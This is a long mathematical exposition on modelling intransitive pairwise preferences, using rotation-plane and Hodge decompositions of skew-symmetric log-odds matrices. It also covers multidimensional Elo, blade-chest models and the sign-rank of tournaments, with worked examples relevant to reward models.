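We can confirm this by applying both sides to p_1. The first term gives λ_1 q_1 and the others give zero, which agrees with L. The same check works for every other p and q and for the leftover directions. These vectors span the space, so the two sides are equal. Bertrand and colleagues take the theorem from a 1975 textbook under the name normal decomposition, while other authors call it the real Schur form.

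The formula also shows that the rank of L is always even. The outputs of L are exactly the linear combinations of the 2k perpendicular vectors p_l and q_l, so its rank is 2k, twice the number of nonzero λ. If n is odd, L must therefore map at least one direction to zero.

### From planes to coordinates

In plane l, response i has one entry in the list q_l and another in the list p_l. Multiply both by √λ_l and call the results a_i and b_i. The contribution of this plane to L_ij is then the plane score

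a_i b_j − b_i a_j,

and adding the scores from all k planes gives L_ij exactly. If the points for i and j lie at distances R_i and R_j from the origin, and θ is the anticlockwise angle from i to j, the plane score equals R_i R_j sin θ. As Constantine and Gower (1978), in *Graphical Representation of Asymmetric Matrices*, point out, this is twice the area of the triangle formed by the two points and the origin, with a sign that depends on the order of the points.

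The distance between two points on such a plot is therefore an unreliable guide to the advantage of one response over the other. Points at (10, 0) and (10, 1) are close together but have a plane score of 10, while (10, 0) and (−10, 0) are far apart and have a score of zero. Two responses tie in a plane whenever they lie on the same line through the origin, whether on the same side of the origin or on opposite sides. For given distances from the origin, the advantage is greatest when the two points are 90 degrees apart, as measured from the origin.

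We can now prove how many coordinates an exact fit needs. Suppose a model gives response i a vector v_i of d numbers and sets

L_ij = v_iᵀ W v_j,

where W is any fixed skew-symmetric matrix. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe language-model preference models that use this formula. If we stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix V, the whole table is L = VWVᵀ. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, and W has only d rows, so the rank of L is at most d. No model of this kind can fit L exactly with fewer coordinates than its rank. In the other direction, the decomposition supplies two coordinates for each of the k planes, which is 2k in all, and that is the rank. The smallest embedding dimension for an exact fit therefore equals the rank of L.

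So n responses need at most n coordinates each if n is even, or n − 1 if n is odd. Some tables need that many. One example is the five-option version of rock-paper-scissors that adds Lizard and Spock, where each option is favored over two others and loses to the other two more often than not. If the favored option wins each matchup 80% of the time, the table's λ values are 4.267 and 1.007, so it needs two planes, or four coordinates per option.

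With 100 responses and a full rank of 100, the model stores 10,000 numbers to reproduce a table with 4,950 free entries. It stores fewer numbers than the table only if the rank is below 50. Random errors in the estimated probabilities almost always raise a measured table's rank to the maximum, so for real data it is more useful to ask how well a few planes approximate the table.

### Rock-paper-scissors and Bradley–Terry in one plane

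In the log-odds table for rock-paper-scissors at 80%, the rows for Rock, Paper and Scissors are (0, −1.386, 1.386), (1.386, 0, −1.386) and (−1.386, 1.386, 0). Multiplying the table by p = (0, −0.707, 0.707) gives (1.960, −0.980, −0.980), which is 2.401 times the unit vector q = (0.816, −0.408, −0.408). So λ is 2.401, or √3 · 1.386. The leftover direction is (1, 1, 1), which L sends to zero because each option's win and loss cancel. After scaling by √λ, the coordinates are:

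| | a | b | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.265 | 0 | 0° |
| Scissors | −0.633 | 1.096 | 120° |
| Paper | −0.633 | −1.096 | 240° |

All three points lie 1.265 from the origin, at the same angles as in the earlier model with one angle per response. The squared radius, 1.601, equals the constant c in that model. Rock's plane score against Scissors is 1.265 · 1.096 − 0 · (−0.633) = 1.386, as required.

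Each entry of the Bradley–Terry matrix, r_i − r_j, is already a plane score, because it equals r_i · 1 − 1 · r_j. Response i has coordinates (r_i, 1), so the responses lie on a horizontal line at height 1, with higher rewards further to the right. Seen from the origin, a response with a lower reward is always anticlockwise of one with a higher reward, by less than 180 degrees, so the higher reward wins. The triangles formed by the origin and two responses all have the same height, so their areas depend only on the length of the base, which is the difference in rewards.

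A plane can therefore hold either a cycle or a Bradley–Terry ranking, depending on where the points lie. If every point lies strictly on one side of some line through the origin, the points fit within an angle of less than 180 degrees. Each response then beats every response anticlockwise of it, which gives a ranking (with ties for points in the same direction). If the points surround the origin, the line through the origin and any response has points on both sides, so every response loses to another. If we keep moving from a response to one that beats it, we eventually revisit a response, which completes a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues state this rule in terms of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

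Responses can have a consistent ranking even if their points do not lie on a straight line. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a probability of 80%. We saw earlier that no Bradley–Terry rewards fit these probabilities, but any table of three responses fits in one plane. Here the points (1.386, 0) for A, (1.386, 1) for B and (0, 1) for C reproduce all three log-odds. These points form a corner, so the log-odds do not add up as Bradley–Terry rewards require.

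One plane can also hold longer cycles. Fishburn gives an example with four gambles, whose payoffs depend on which of four equally likely states occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Gamble 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

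All four gambles have the same average payoff, $8,500. But gamble 1 pays more than gamble 2 in three of the four states, and the same is true of 2 against 3, 3 against 4, and 4 against 1. A judge who picks a state at random and chooses the gamble that pays more in it will make each of these choices with a probability of 75%, or log-odds of 1.099. Gambles 1 and 3 tie, as do 2 and 4. Four points at 90-degree intervals on a circle of radius 1.048 reproduce the table, with tied gambles on opposite sides of the origin.

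A response at the origin ties with every other response. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard retell a standard example in *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets*, in which a child is indifferent between a pony and a bicycle. Adding a bell makes the bicycle better, yet the child is still indifferent between it and the pony. We cannot represent this by giving each option a single utility, because the pony's utility would have to equal two different numbers. We can represent it in a plane by putting the pony at the origin, the bicycle with a bell at (1, 0) and the plain bicycle at (0, 1).

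The coordinates are not unique, because rotating a plane about the origin leaves every area unchanged. So does a shear, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height. Bradley–Terry points all have height 1, so a shear moves them all by the same distance, which adds the same constant to every reward.

Constantine and Gower used straight lines on these plots to find additive structure in data. In one example, subjects smelled one of seven substances and then tried to detect another. Smelling dioxan first reduced the share who could detect cyclopentanol by 28.6 percentage points, but smelling cyclopentanol first reduced the share who could detect dioxan by only 8.5. Half the difference, 10.05, is the skew-symmetric entry for this pair. The seven points lay close to a straight line, so Constantine and Gower gave each substance a single score. The difference between the scores for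 dioxan (4.2) and cyclopentanol (−4.7) predicts an entry of 8.9. In a second table, for a partly different set of seven substances, five points lay nearly on a line through the origin, which correctly indicated that those five affected one another about equally in both directions.

### Keeping only the largest planes

If we want fewer coordinates than the rank, we should keep the planes with the largest λ. The squared entries of one plane's matrix, λ(q pᵀ − p qᵀ), add up to 2λ², because p and q have length 1 and are perpendicular. The planes are also perpendicular to each other, so the squared entries of the full matrix add up to twice the sum of all the λ². When we drop some planes, the squared error is twice the sum of the dropped λ².

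No other matrix of the same rank has a smaller squared error. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, the best approximation of a given rank keeps the largest singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches perpendicular directions. In a skew-symmetric matrix, each λ appears twice as a singular value, once for p and once for q. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) compares the method with principal component analysis, which also summarises data by the few directions that account for most of the variation.

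In the smell experiments, the largest plane accounted for 87.0% of the sum of squares in the first table and 76.6% in the second. Seven substances allow only three planes, so the largest must account for at least a third, which makes these shares less impressive than they seem.

A high share of the sum of squares does not guarantee the right winners either. For the four budget proposals, the log-odds that a randomly drawn delegate votes for one over another form a table of rank 4, with λ values of 3.159 and 0.716. The larger plane holds 95.1% of the sum of squares, but on its own it gives the wrong winner between B and C.

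| Pair | Share preferring the first | Log-odds | Log-odds from one plane | Share predicted from one plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.368 | 59% |
| A against C | 45% | −0.201 | −0.259 | 44% |
| A against D | 90% | 2.197 | 2.268 | 91% |
| B against C | 55% | 0.201 | −0.313 | 42% |
| B against D | 45% | −0.201 | −0.259 | 44% |
| C against D | 90% | 2.197 | 2.114 | 89% |

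The delegates' majorities contain two cycles, A–B–C and B–C–D. The approximation contains none and ranks the proposals C, A, D, B, because squared error gives most weight to the two lopsided contests and the closest ones are easy to reverse. Another arrangement in one plane, with A at 0 degrees, D at 60, B at 120 and C at 270, predicts all six winners correctly, but its squared error is larger. In the five-option game with Lizard and Spock, the larger plane holds a slightly smaller share, 94.7%, but predicts every winner correctly, with probabilities of 84% or 73% instead of 80%.

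Squared error in log-odds also differs from the loss used to train reward models. Moving from 99% to 99.9% changes the log-odds by 2.31, compared with only 0.41 for moving from 50% to 60%. A truncated decomposition may use most of its coordinates to fit pairs whose winner is hardly in doubt. It also requires a finite log-odds value for every pair. Bertrand and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting planes to the win rates with a log loss. They add one plane at a time and adjust its two lists of coordinates in turn.

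### From tables to functions

A finite table covers only the responses in it, but the set of possible responses may be unlimited. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) extend the decomposition to this case in *Disc Game Dynamics*. They study evolution and learning in competitive games, where traits such as an animal's body mass can vary continuously. They replace the table with a function f(x, x′), which gives the advantage of a player with traits x over one with traits x′ and changes sign when the players swap places. The sum over the table's columns becomes a weighted average over a population of players.

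Their main condition is that the average of f² over pairs of players from the population is finite, which is true for any bounded advantage. The Hilbert–Schmidt theorem, a standard result about infinite-dimensional spaces, then replaces the eigenvector argument. Each player again gets two coordinates in each plane, and f(x, x′) is the sum of the plane scores for almost all pairs. There may now be infinitely many planes, but keeping those with the largest λ still gives the smallest possible average squared error. This error equals twice the sum of the dropped λ² and shrinks to zero as we add planes.

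The choice of population affects the planes and the order of their λ values, but not the number of planes, as long as the populations cover the same range of players. The rank is therefore a property of the advantage function, while the quality of a truncated fit depends on the population. An approximation with a small average error can still be poor for rare types of player.

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues also prove that players with similar results get similar coordinates. If two players' advantages differ by at most δ against almost every opponent, their positions in a plane differ by at most δ/√λ. This bound is looser when λ is small, and in those planes a slight change in results can move a player far.

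A skew-symmetric function f on an infinite set has finite rank, and so needs only finitely many planes, if it is a finite sum of terms that are each a function of x times a function of x′. Every skew-symmetric polynomial has this form. For example, f(x, x′) = x·x′² − x²·x′ needs a single plane with coordinates (x, x²). Other functions have infinite rank but are close to a function of low rank. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues simulated 800 players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide again and again whether to cooperate. The first plane accounted for 90% of the variance in their results. In that plane, seven simple strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, formed a cycle.

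We can work out one case of infinite rank completely. Place responses all around a circle, and let each beat every response less than 180 degrees anticlockwise of it with a probability of exactly 80%, whatever the angle between them. As a function of the anticlockwise angle θ from x to x′, the log-odds form a square wave, 1.386 on one half of the circle and −1.386 on the other. Its Fourier series is

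f = 1.386 · (4/π) · (sin θ + (1/3) sin 3θ + (1/5) sin 5θ + …).

Each term in the series is the score from one plane. In the plane for sin 3θ, a response at angle t on the original circle sits at angle 3t. The series has infinitely many terms, so an exact fit needs infinitely many planes. The first plane accounts for 81% of the sum of squares, the second for 9% and the third for 3%. But the first plane alone is enough to predict every winner, because sin θ has the same sign as the square wave.

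## 2005 to 2019: separating a ranking from the cycles around it

Splitting a log-odds matrix into rotation planes shows how many coordinates an exact fit needs, but not how much of the matrix a Bradley–Terry ranking could explain by itself. Most of the models in this section give each response a reward, as Bradley–Terry does, and add a few coordinates for whatever the rewards miss. A least-squares calculation called the Hodge decomposition divides any log-odds matrix into a part that rewards can explain and a remainder. It also gives a good approximation to what an ordinary reward model learns from data that no set of rewards can fit exactly.

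### Models with extra coordinates

In 2005, David Causeur and François Husson published a two-dimensional extension of the Bradley–Terry model for taste tests and similar data. Causeur and Husson tested it only on very small datasets, according to Gu, Duan and Kashima in *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison*. The plane score is the simplest way to compare two coordinates. If the lists a and b hold the first and second coordinates of all the items, the log-odds matrix is abᵀ − baᵀ, which has rank at most 2.

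Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed the blade-chest model in 2016. Each player has a blade and a chest, both vectors of D numbers. In one version, a player does well if its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own chest. The other version uses inner products instead of distances:

L_ij = blade_i · chest_j − blade_j · chest_i + r_i − r_j.

The two versions are closely related because expanding the squared distances gives twice the inner-product terms plus a difference between two numbers, one for each player, which the rewards can absorb. Each of the D coordinates contributes one plane score, with the blade as a and the chest as b, so the rank is at most 2D without the rewards and 2D + 2 with them. Gu and colleagues collect the products blade_i · chest_j in a matrix Y of rank at most D, so the non-reward part is Y − Yᵀ.

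Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal, also in 2016, assumed that the matrix of log-odds, or of some other transformation of the probabilities, has low rank, and they filled in its missing entries by matrix completion. For a fixed matrix rank, this lets them rank n items after comparing only on the order of n log n randomly chosen pairs. Fewer comparisons are needed because a low-rank matrix has fewer free parameters. For 100 responses, it has 390 at rank 4 and 197 at rank 2, compared with 4,950 without the low-rank assumption.

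In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues introduced multidimensional Elo, which extends the Elo system that chess federations use to rate players. In Elo, every 400 points of lead multiplies a player's predicted odds of winning by 10, so the ratings are Bradley–Terry rewards in different units. Multidimensional Elo adds k rotation planes to these ratings, and its matrix of log-odds has rank at most 2k + 2.

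They tried one plane on eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle.

| Pair | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs, while the extended model gets all three right. Across all eight programs, the extended model reduces the log loss from 1.41 to 1.27. Some improvement is unsurprising, since it has three numbers per program instead of one.

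A year later, in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) used a single plane without ratings as a test case for learning algorithms. In their disc game, players are points in a disc and the plane score decides who has the advantage, so the rank is 2. They spread the players evenly over the disc, so the average opponent is at the centre and every player has an average score of zero. If most players were on one side of the disc, the same rule would give some players a positive average score and others a negative one.

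The 2019 paper also states that the longest cycle in a game sets a lower bound on the game's dimension. In its example, n agents in a cycle produce a matrix of rank n − 1 if n is odd and n − 2 if n is even. These ranks are correct if each agent beats the next by the same margin and all other pairs tie. The bound does not hold in general, because a cycle of any length can fit in one plane, so a long cycle alone is not evidence of a high rank.

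| Model | Log-odds matrix | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry or Elo | r1ᵀ − 1rᵀ | 2 |
| One plane, including the disc game | abᵀ − baᵀ | 2 |
| Blade-chest with D coordinates | Y − Yᵀ + r1ᵀ − 1rᵀ | 2D + 2 |
| Low-rank ranking | any skew-symmetric matrix of the assumed rank | the assumed rank |
| Multidimensional Elo with k planes | r1ᵀ − 1rᵀ plus k planes | 2k + 2 |

In the table, 1 stands for the list of ones, so that r1ᵀ − 1rᵀ has the entries r_i − r_j.

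### The least-squares ranking

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, asked which rewards come closest to a given table of comparisons. Suppose every pair counts equally, and choose rewards s_i that minimise the sum of (L_ij − s_i + s_j)² over all pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each s_i is zero, which gives

Σ_j (L_ij − s_i + s_j) = 0.

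Rewards are only defined up to a constant, so we can make them add to zero. The equation then becomes

s_i = (1/n) Σ_j L_ij.

The least-squares reward of a response is its average log-odds against all n responses, including the zero against itself. Averaging over only the other n − 1 responses would multiply every reward by n/(n − 1). If the table holds vote margins instead of log-odds, the average is equivalent to the Borda count, a long-established voting rule.

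Call the part that the rewards explain the ranking part, with entries s_i − s_j, and the remainder the cyclic part, C. The first equation states that every row of C adds to zero, so each response's advantages over some responses exactly offset its disadvantages against others. Substituting the averages gives another formula for the cyclic part:

C_ij = (1/n) Σ_k (L_ij + L_jk + L_ki).

Each entry of C is the average of the triangle sums through that pair, so C is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry rewards fit the table. The two parts are also perpendicular, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. The squared entries of L therefore add up to the same total as the squared entries of the two parts combined. Jiang and colleagues use the size of C as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

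Papers in this field often call the ranking part "transitive", which can mislead, because preferences without any cycle can still have a cyclic part. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a probability of 80%, so the true log-odds are 1.386 for every pair. The least-squares rewards are 0.924, 0 and −0.924, which predict log-odds of 1.848 for A against C and 0.924 for each of the other two pairs. The cyclic part makes up the difference, with 0.462 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A. It is called cyclic because each of its rows sums to zero, even though the preferences themselves contain no cycle.

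If some pairs were never compared, the remainder splits into a piece that comes from triangles and a piece that Jiang and colleagues call harmonic, which adds to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop. In their example, gourmets may disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistencies are then local, and the ranking is reliable for items far apart on the list. A large harmonic piece would make those distant comparisons doubtful too, but it is unlikely when few pairs are missing. In the Netflix data that Jiang and colleagues examined, more than 99% of the possible ratings were blank, but fewer than 0.22% of pairs of films lacked a viewer who had rated both.

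### Splitting one table in two ways

Here is a table of three responses that mixes a ranking with a cycle.

| Pair | Share preferring the first | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B against C | 69% | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| C against A | 62% | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The row for A contains 0, 1.4 and −0.5, so its reward is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. B gets −0.2 and C gets −0.1. The log-odds around the triangle add to 1.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.7, and each pair gets a third of this, 0.9, as its cyclic part. The squared log-odds of the three pairs add to 2.85, and the ranking part accounts for 0.42 of that, or 15%. C gets a higher reward than B, although 69% of judges prefer B to C, because B loses heavily to A while C beats A.

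The plane decomposition represents this whole table with one plane, the only one a table of three responses has, here with λ = √2.85 ≈ 1.688. The points (1.4, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−0.8, −0.357) for C reproduce all the log-odds. The Hodge decomposition instead splits the table into two matrices, each of rank 2, whose sum also has rank 2.

The two methods differ because the ranking part must have the form s1ᵀ − 1sᵀ. Its plane therefore always contains the list of ones, and only s is free. The plane decomposition instead takes the plane with the largest λ, whatever arrangement of points that plane contains. This first plane always fits at least as well as the ranking part in squared error, but it need not represent a ranking.

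The individual planes also do not show whether the whole table contains cycles. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proves that some games without cycles split into exactly two planes that are each cyclic, and calls this split the normal decomposition. A later theorem shows that a single plane is either wholly cyclic or wholly transitive, but this does not hold for sums of planes.

Once a model has a reward, the number of extra coordinates it needs is the rank of C, the matrix left after removing the ranking part from L. This rank is either the same as the rank of L or exactly two lower. The ranking part has rank at most 2, and the rank of a sum is never more than the sum of the ranks, so removing the ranking part lowers the rank by at most two. It also cannot raise the rank. Let P be the matrix that subtracts a list's average from each of its entries. Because the rewards are row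 averages, C = PLP, and multiplying by P cannot increase the rank. Skew-symmetric matrices have even rank, so the rank cannot fall by one. For a Bradley–Terry table it falls from 2 to 0, and for the mixed table above it stays at 2.

No other choice of rewards leaves a remainder of lower rank. If we subtract r1ᵀ − 1rᵀ from L for any rewards r and then multiply by P on both sides, the ranking term vanishes and C remains. So a model with rewards and planes needs one number per response for the reward and as many more as the rank of C. This is one fewer than a model with only planes needs when C has lower rank than L, and one more otherwise.

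Multidimensional Elo has a further restriction that matters for small tables: Balduzzi and colleagues require the planes' coordinate lists to be perpendicular to each other, to the ratings and to the list of ones. This keeps the ranking and the planes from overlapping, but the cyclic part of a real table need not be perpendicular to the ratings. The restricted model cannot reproduce our mixed table because it would need four perpendicular directions in a three-dimensional space. Without the restriction, one plane and a reward are enough to reproduce the table.

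### What a scalar reward learner returns

Reward models minimise log loss rather than squared error, but the two give almost the same rewards when preference probabilities are near 50%. Xing proves this assuming that the compared pairs connect all the responses and that no log-odds exceed some small number ε in size. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry rewards then equal the least-squares rewards, with each pair weighted by how often it appears, up to an error of order ε³. This is because a Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's total wins, and replacing the logistic function σ(z) with its small-z approximation, 1/2 + z/4, turns that condition into the least-squares equation. The least-squares fit is a projection that keeps the ranking part of the preferences and discards the cyclic part.

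This can reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better item in every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the attention factor again varies between pairs. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. Relative to C, the row averages are 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B, so B ranks first. The reversal also occurs at larger ε. With ε = 0.4, 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations for these shares gives rewards of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model wrongly predicts that most judges prefer B to A, because B's large margin over C raises its reward.

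Whether this is a mistake depends on why the margins differ. Besides the attention factor, Xing's model allows each pair a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format, which adds to the log-odds. Comparisons alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults, because for any choice of rewards and attention factors, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. If we rule out defaults, the majority in every pair must favour the response with the higher reward, so only the order A, B, C fits, but if we allow them, B could be the best response, and more votes of the same kind would not settle the question.

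Xing also calculates how much discarding the cyclic part increases the loss. Under the same assumptions, the average loss of the best scalar reward exceeds the attainable minimum by one eighth of the weighted average of C_ij² over the compared pairs, with an error of order ε³. We can check this against the earlier balanced cycles, where C contains all of the log-odds.

| Majority in each pair | Predicted extra loss | Actual extra loss |
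|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 66.7% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 80% | 0.240 | 0.193 |

The formula works well for mild preferences and overstates the loss by about a quarter at 80%.

Because the projection is weighted, the rewards depend on which pairs judges see most often, unless some rewards fit the log-odds exactly. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that when no rewards fit exactly, at least two ways of choosing the pairs lead to different final ratings. Any fixed way of choosing pairs that connects all the players leads to only one final rating. Their proof uses pairings without loops, which rewards can always fit. In rock-paper-scissors at 80%, if judges compare only Rock with Scissors and Scissors with Paper, the rewards are 2.773 for Rock, 1.386 for Scissors and 0 for Paper. These imply a 94% chance that Rock beats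 Paper, when the true chance is 20%. Leaving out a different pair would put a different response on top.

Adding a copy of a response has a similar effect. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a second copy of one player in a balanced cycle raises the rating of whichever player beats it. With two identical Scissors and all pairs compared equally, Rock's reward rises from 0 to 0.31 and Paper's falls to −0.31, although neither has changed. They propose weighting opponents by an unbeaten lottery instead of equally. The two copies then share the weight of one Scissors, and all the scores return to zero.

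### Cycles that a coarse representation hides

So far we have assumed that the learner can give every response its own reward. A network that cannot distinguish some responses can fit only the average of their preferences, and averaging can hide a cycle. In the earlier example from Dong and colleagues, the network with one feature merges responses 1 and 3 of a three-way cycle. Response 2 loses to response 1 with probability 2/3 and to response 3 with probability 1/3, so on average it ties with the merged pair, and equal rewards fit these averages perfectly. The cycle appears only when a second feature separates responses 1 and 3.

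Dong and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. For any margin δ between 0 and 1/2,

extra loss ≥ 2e + (m²/2) · q, where m = ln((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average squared difference between the true preference probabilities and the averages available to the network. q is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in those averages, with every majority at least 1/2 + δ. Each cycle counts in proportion to the smallest p(1 − p) among its three pairs. The theorem covers rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the averages. For rock-paper-scissors with 80% majorities, responses drawn independently and all three distinguishable, δ = 0.3 gives a bound of 0.034. The actual extra loss is 0.128, so the bound is valid but loose.

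Dong and colleagues assume that each richer representation still distinguishes everything the coarser one did, so e cannot rise as representations get richer. They also prove that, for δ below 1/4, q is at least q* − 3e/δ². Here q* is a similar weighted frequency of cycles in the true preferences, with majorities of at least 1/2 + 2δ. This lower bound on q therefore cannot fall as representations get richer.

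Their abstract makes the stronger claim that a richer representation increases the loss from cycles. The theorem does not establish this, because the loss can fall while its lower bound rises. We can adapt the earlier example of scores drawn at random to show such a fall. Take nine responses, numbered 1 to 9, with Bradley–Terry rewards of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45. Suppose a coarse network can only distinguish three groups: A with responses 2, 4 and 9, B with 1, 6 and 8, and C with 3, 5 and 7. On average, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 55% of the time, so the preferences between groups form a cycle that no rewards can fit. A network that distinguishes all nine responses can fit every preference exactly, so it has no loss from cycles.

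## 2021: how many dimensions a pattern of wins and losses needs

A direction-only fit can need far fewer dimensions than an exact fit. In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) studied the minimum number needed for a given tournament, or record of who beats whom. This minimum is the tournament's sign-rank, the smallest rank of any skew-symmetric matrix whose entries have the right signs. It is always even, so we can count it in planes of two dimensions each.

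### What fits in one plane

As we have seen, any three responses fit in one plane, whatever their probabilities. A single cycle of any length also fits in a plane. Veerathu and Rajkumar's *On The Structure of Parametric Tournaments with Application to Ranking*, also published in 2021, places the cycle's k responses in order at equal angles around a circle. Each response beats the next one anticlockwise, and the last beats the first. If k is odd, no two points lie opposite each other, so every pair has a winner. If k is even, opposite responses tie, but moving the points slightly breaks the ties without changing any other result.

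### A winner above a cycle

If we add a fourth response, Dynamite, to rock-paper-scissors, and most judges prefer it to each of the other three, the pattern does not fit in one plane.

For an algebraic proof, number Dynamite 1, Rock 2, Scissors 3 and Paper 4. Any four responses in one plane satisfy

L_12 L_34 − L_13 L_24 + L_14 L_23 = 0.

This follows from replacing each L_ij with its plane score a_i b_j − b_i a_j and multiplying out, which gives twelve products that cancel in pairs. In our example, L_12, L_13 and L_14 are positive because Dynamite wins. L_23 and L_34 are positive because Rock beats Scissors and Scissors beats Paper, and L_24 is negative because Paper beats Rock. All three terms, including the one with the minus sign, are positive, so they cannot add up to zero and the table has rank 4, whatever the margins. If Dynamite loses to all three instead, all three terms are negative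 and the rank is still 4.

The geometric proof also works for longer cycles. In a plane, Dynamite beats only the responses that lie less than 180 degrees anticlockwise of it. If it beats all the others, they must all lie on one side of the line through Dynamite and the origin. Responses in a half-plane form a ranking, as we saw earlier, so they can't form a cycle.

We can also work out what happens if we force this table into one plane. Suppose each member of the cycle beats the next with log-odds a, and Dynamite beats each of them with log-odds b. The decomposition from the 1970s gives one plane for the cycle, with λ = √3 · a, and another for Dynamite's lead, with λ = √3 · b. Dynamite is at the origin of the first plane, and Rock, Paper and Scissors share one point in the second. Keeping only the plane with the larger λ therefore loses either Dynamite's lead or the cycle. Here are two examples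 in which each member of the cycle beats the next 80% of the time.

| Dynamite's share against each | λ of the cycle | λ of Dynamite's lead | Prediction from the larger plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.401 | 0.702 | The cycle is correct, but Dynamite ties with everyone |
| 90% | 2.401 | 3.806 | Dynamite's wins are correct, but the other three tie |

In the first row, the larger plane accounts for 92% of the sum of squares but misses all of Dynamite's wins. If we care about winners instead of squared error, the ranking Dynamite, Rock, Scissors, Paper is better because it gets five of the six pairs right, though no arrangement in one plane gets all six.

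### Locally transitive tournaments

A tournament is locally transitive if, for every response, there is no cycle among the responses it beats or among those that beat it. Any tournament with a cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to rule out two patterns of four responses, a three-cycle plus a response that either beats all three or loses to all three. Rajkumar and his co-authors prove that the locally transitive tournaments are exactly those that can be represented in one plane.

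One half of the theorem follows from the geometric proof. In a plane, the responses that i beats all lie in one half-plane and those that beat i lie in the other. Each group can be ranked by angle, so neither contains a cycle.

The other half depends on what happens when we replace a response's vector with its negative. Every plane score that involves the response changes sign, so its wins become losses and its losses become wins. All other comparisons and the number of dimensions stay the same. Rajkumar and colleagues put two tournaments in the same flip class if such reversals, together with renaming the responses, turn one into the other. All members of a flip class therefore have the same sign-rank.

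Flipping a response cannot create or remove either of the two excluded patterns. Each term of the four-response formula contains each response exactly once, so a flip reverses the signs of all three terms and doesn't change whether they agree. Counting confirms that only the excluded patterns have three terms of the same sign. The three terms share no entries, so their signs agree in a quarter of the 64 possible tournaments on four labelled responses, which is 16. There are also 16 ways to build an excluded pattern: four choices of the response outside the cycle, two directions for the cycle, and two options for whether the fourth response wins or loses.

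Any locally transitive tournament can be turned into a ranking by choosing one response and flipping all those that beat it. The chosen response then beats every other response. The others cannot contain a cycle, because a three-cycle whose members all lose to the same response is an excluded pattern. The ranking fits in one plane with the Bradley–Terry coordinates (r_i, 1). Negating the vectors of the flipped responses restores the original tournament, and every vector stays in the plane.

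We can apply the method to the five-option game with Lizard and Spock. Paper and Spock beat Rock, so we flip those two. The results then follow the ranking Rock, Paper, Scissors, Spock, Lizard, and we can give these options the rewards 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

| | Point after the flip | Point in the original game | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | Scissors, Lizard |
| Paper | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Rock, Spock |
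| Scissors | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Paper, Lizard |
| Spock | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | Rock, Scissors |
| Lizard | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | Paper, Spock |

Lizard's plane score against Spock, for example, is (−2)(−1) − 1 · 1 = 1, so Lizard wins.

An exact fit to a locally transitive tournament can need far more than two dimensions. *Extremal Number of Arborescences* (Bandekar, Csikvári and colleagues, 2024) uses a matrix with 1 for each win, −1 for each loss and zeros on the diagonal. It proves that a tournament is locally transitive if and only if the submatrix for every subset with an even number of responses has determinant 1. For a locally transitive tournament with 100 responses, the whole matrix therefore has a nonzero determinant and full rank. If every majority is equally large, an exact fit needs 100 dimensions, while a fit that only has to predict each winner needs two.

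Flipping also gives a quick test for whether a tournament fits in one plane. We choose any response, flip those that beat it, and check whether the result is a ranking. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 114 tournaments from real elections, surveys and similar sources, and found that 76 were locally transitive.

According to Veerathu and Rajkumar, a locally transitive tournament that is not a ranking splits into an odd number of groups arranged in a circle. The members of each group form a ranking, and each member beats everyone in the next half of the other groups around the circle. The four budget proposals from the earlier voting example form three groups, which are A and D, then B, then C. A beats D, both beat B, B beats C, and C beats both A and D.
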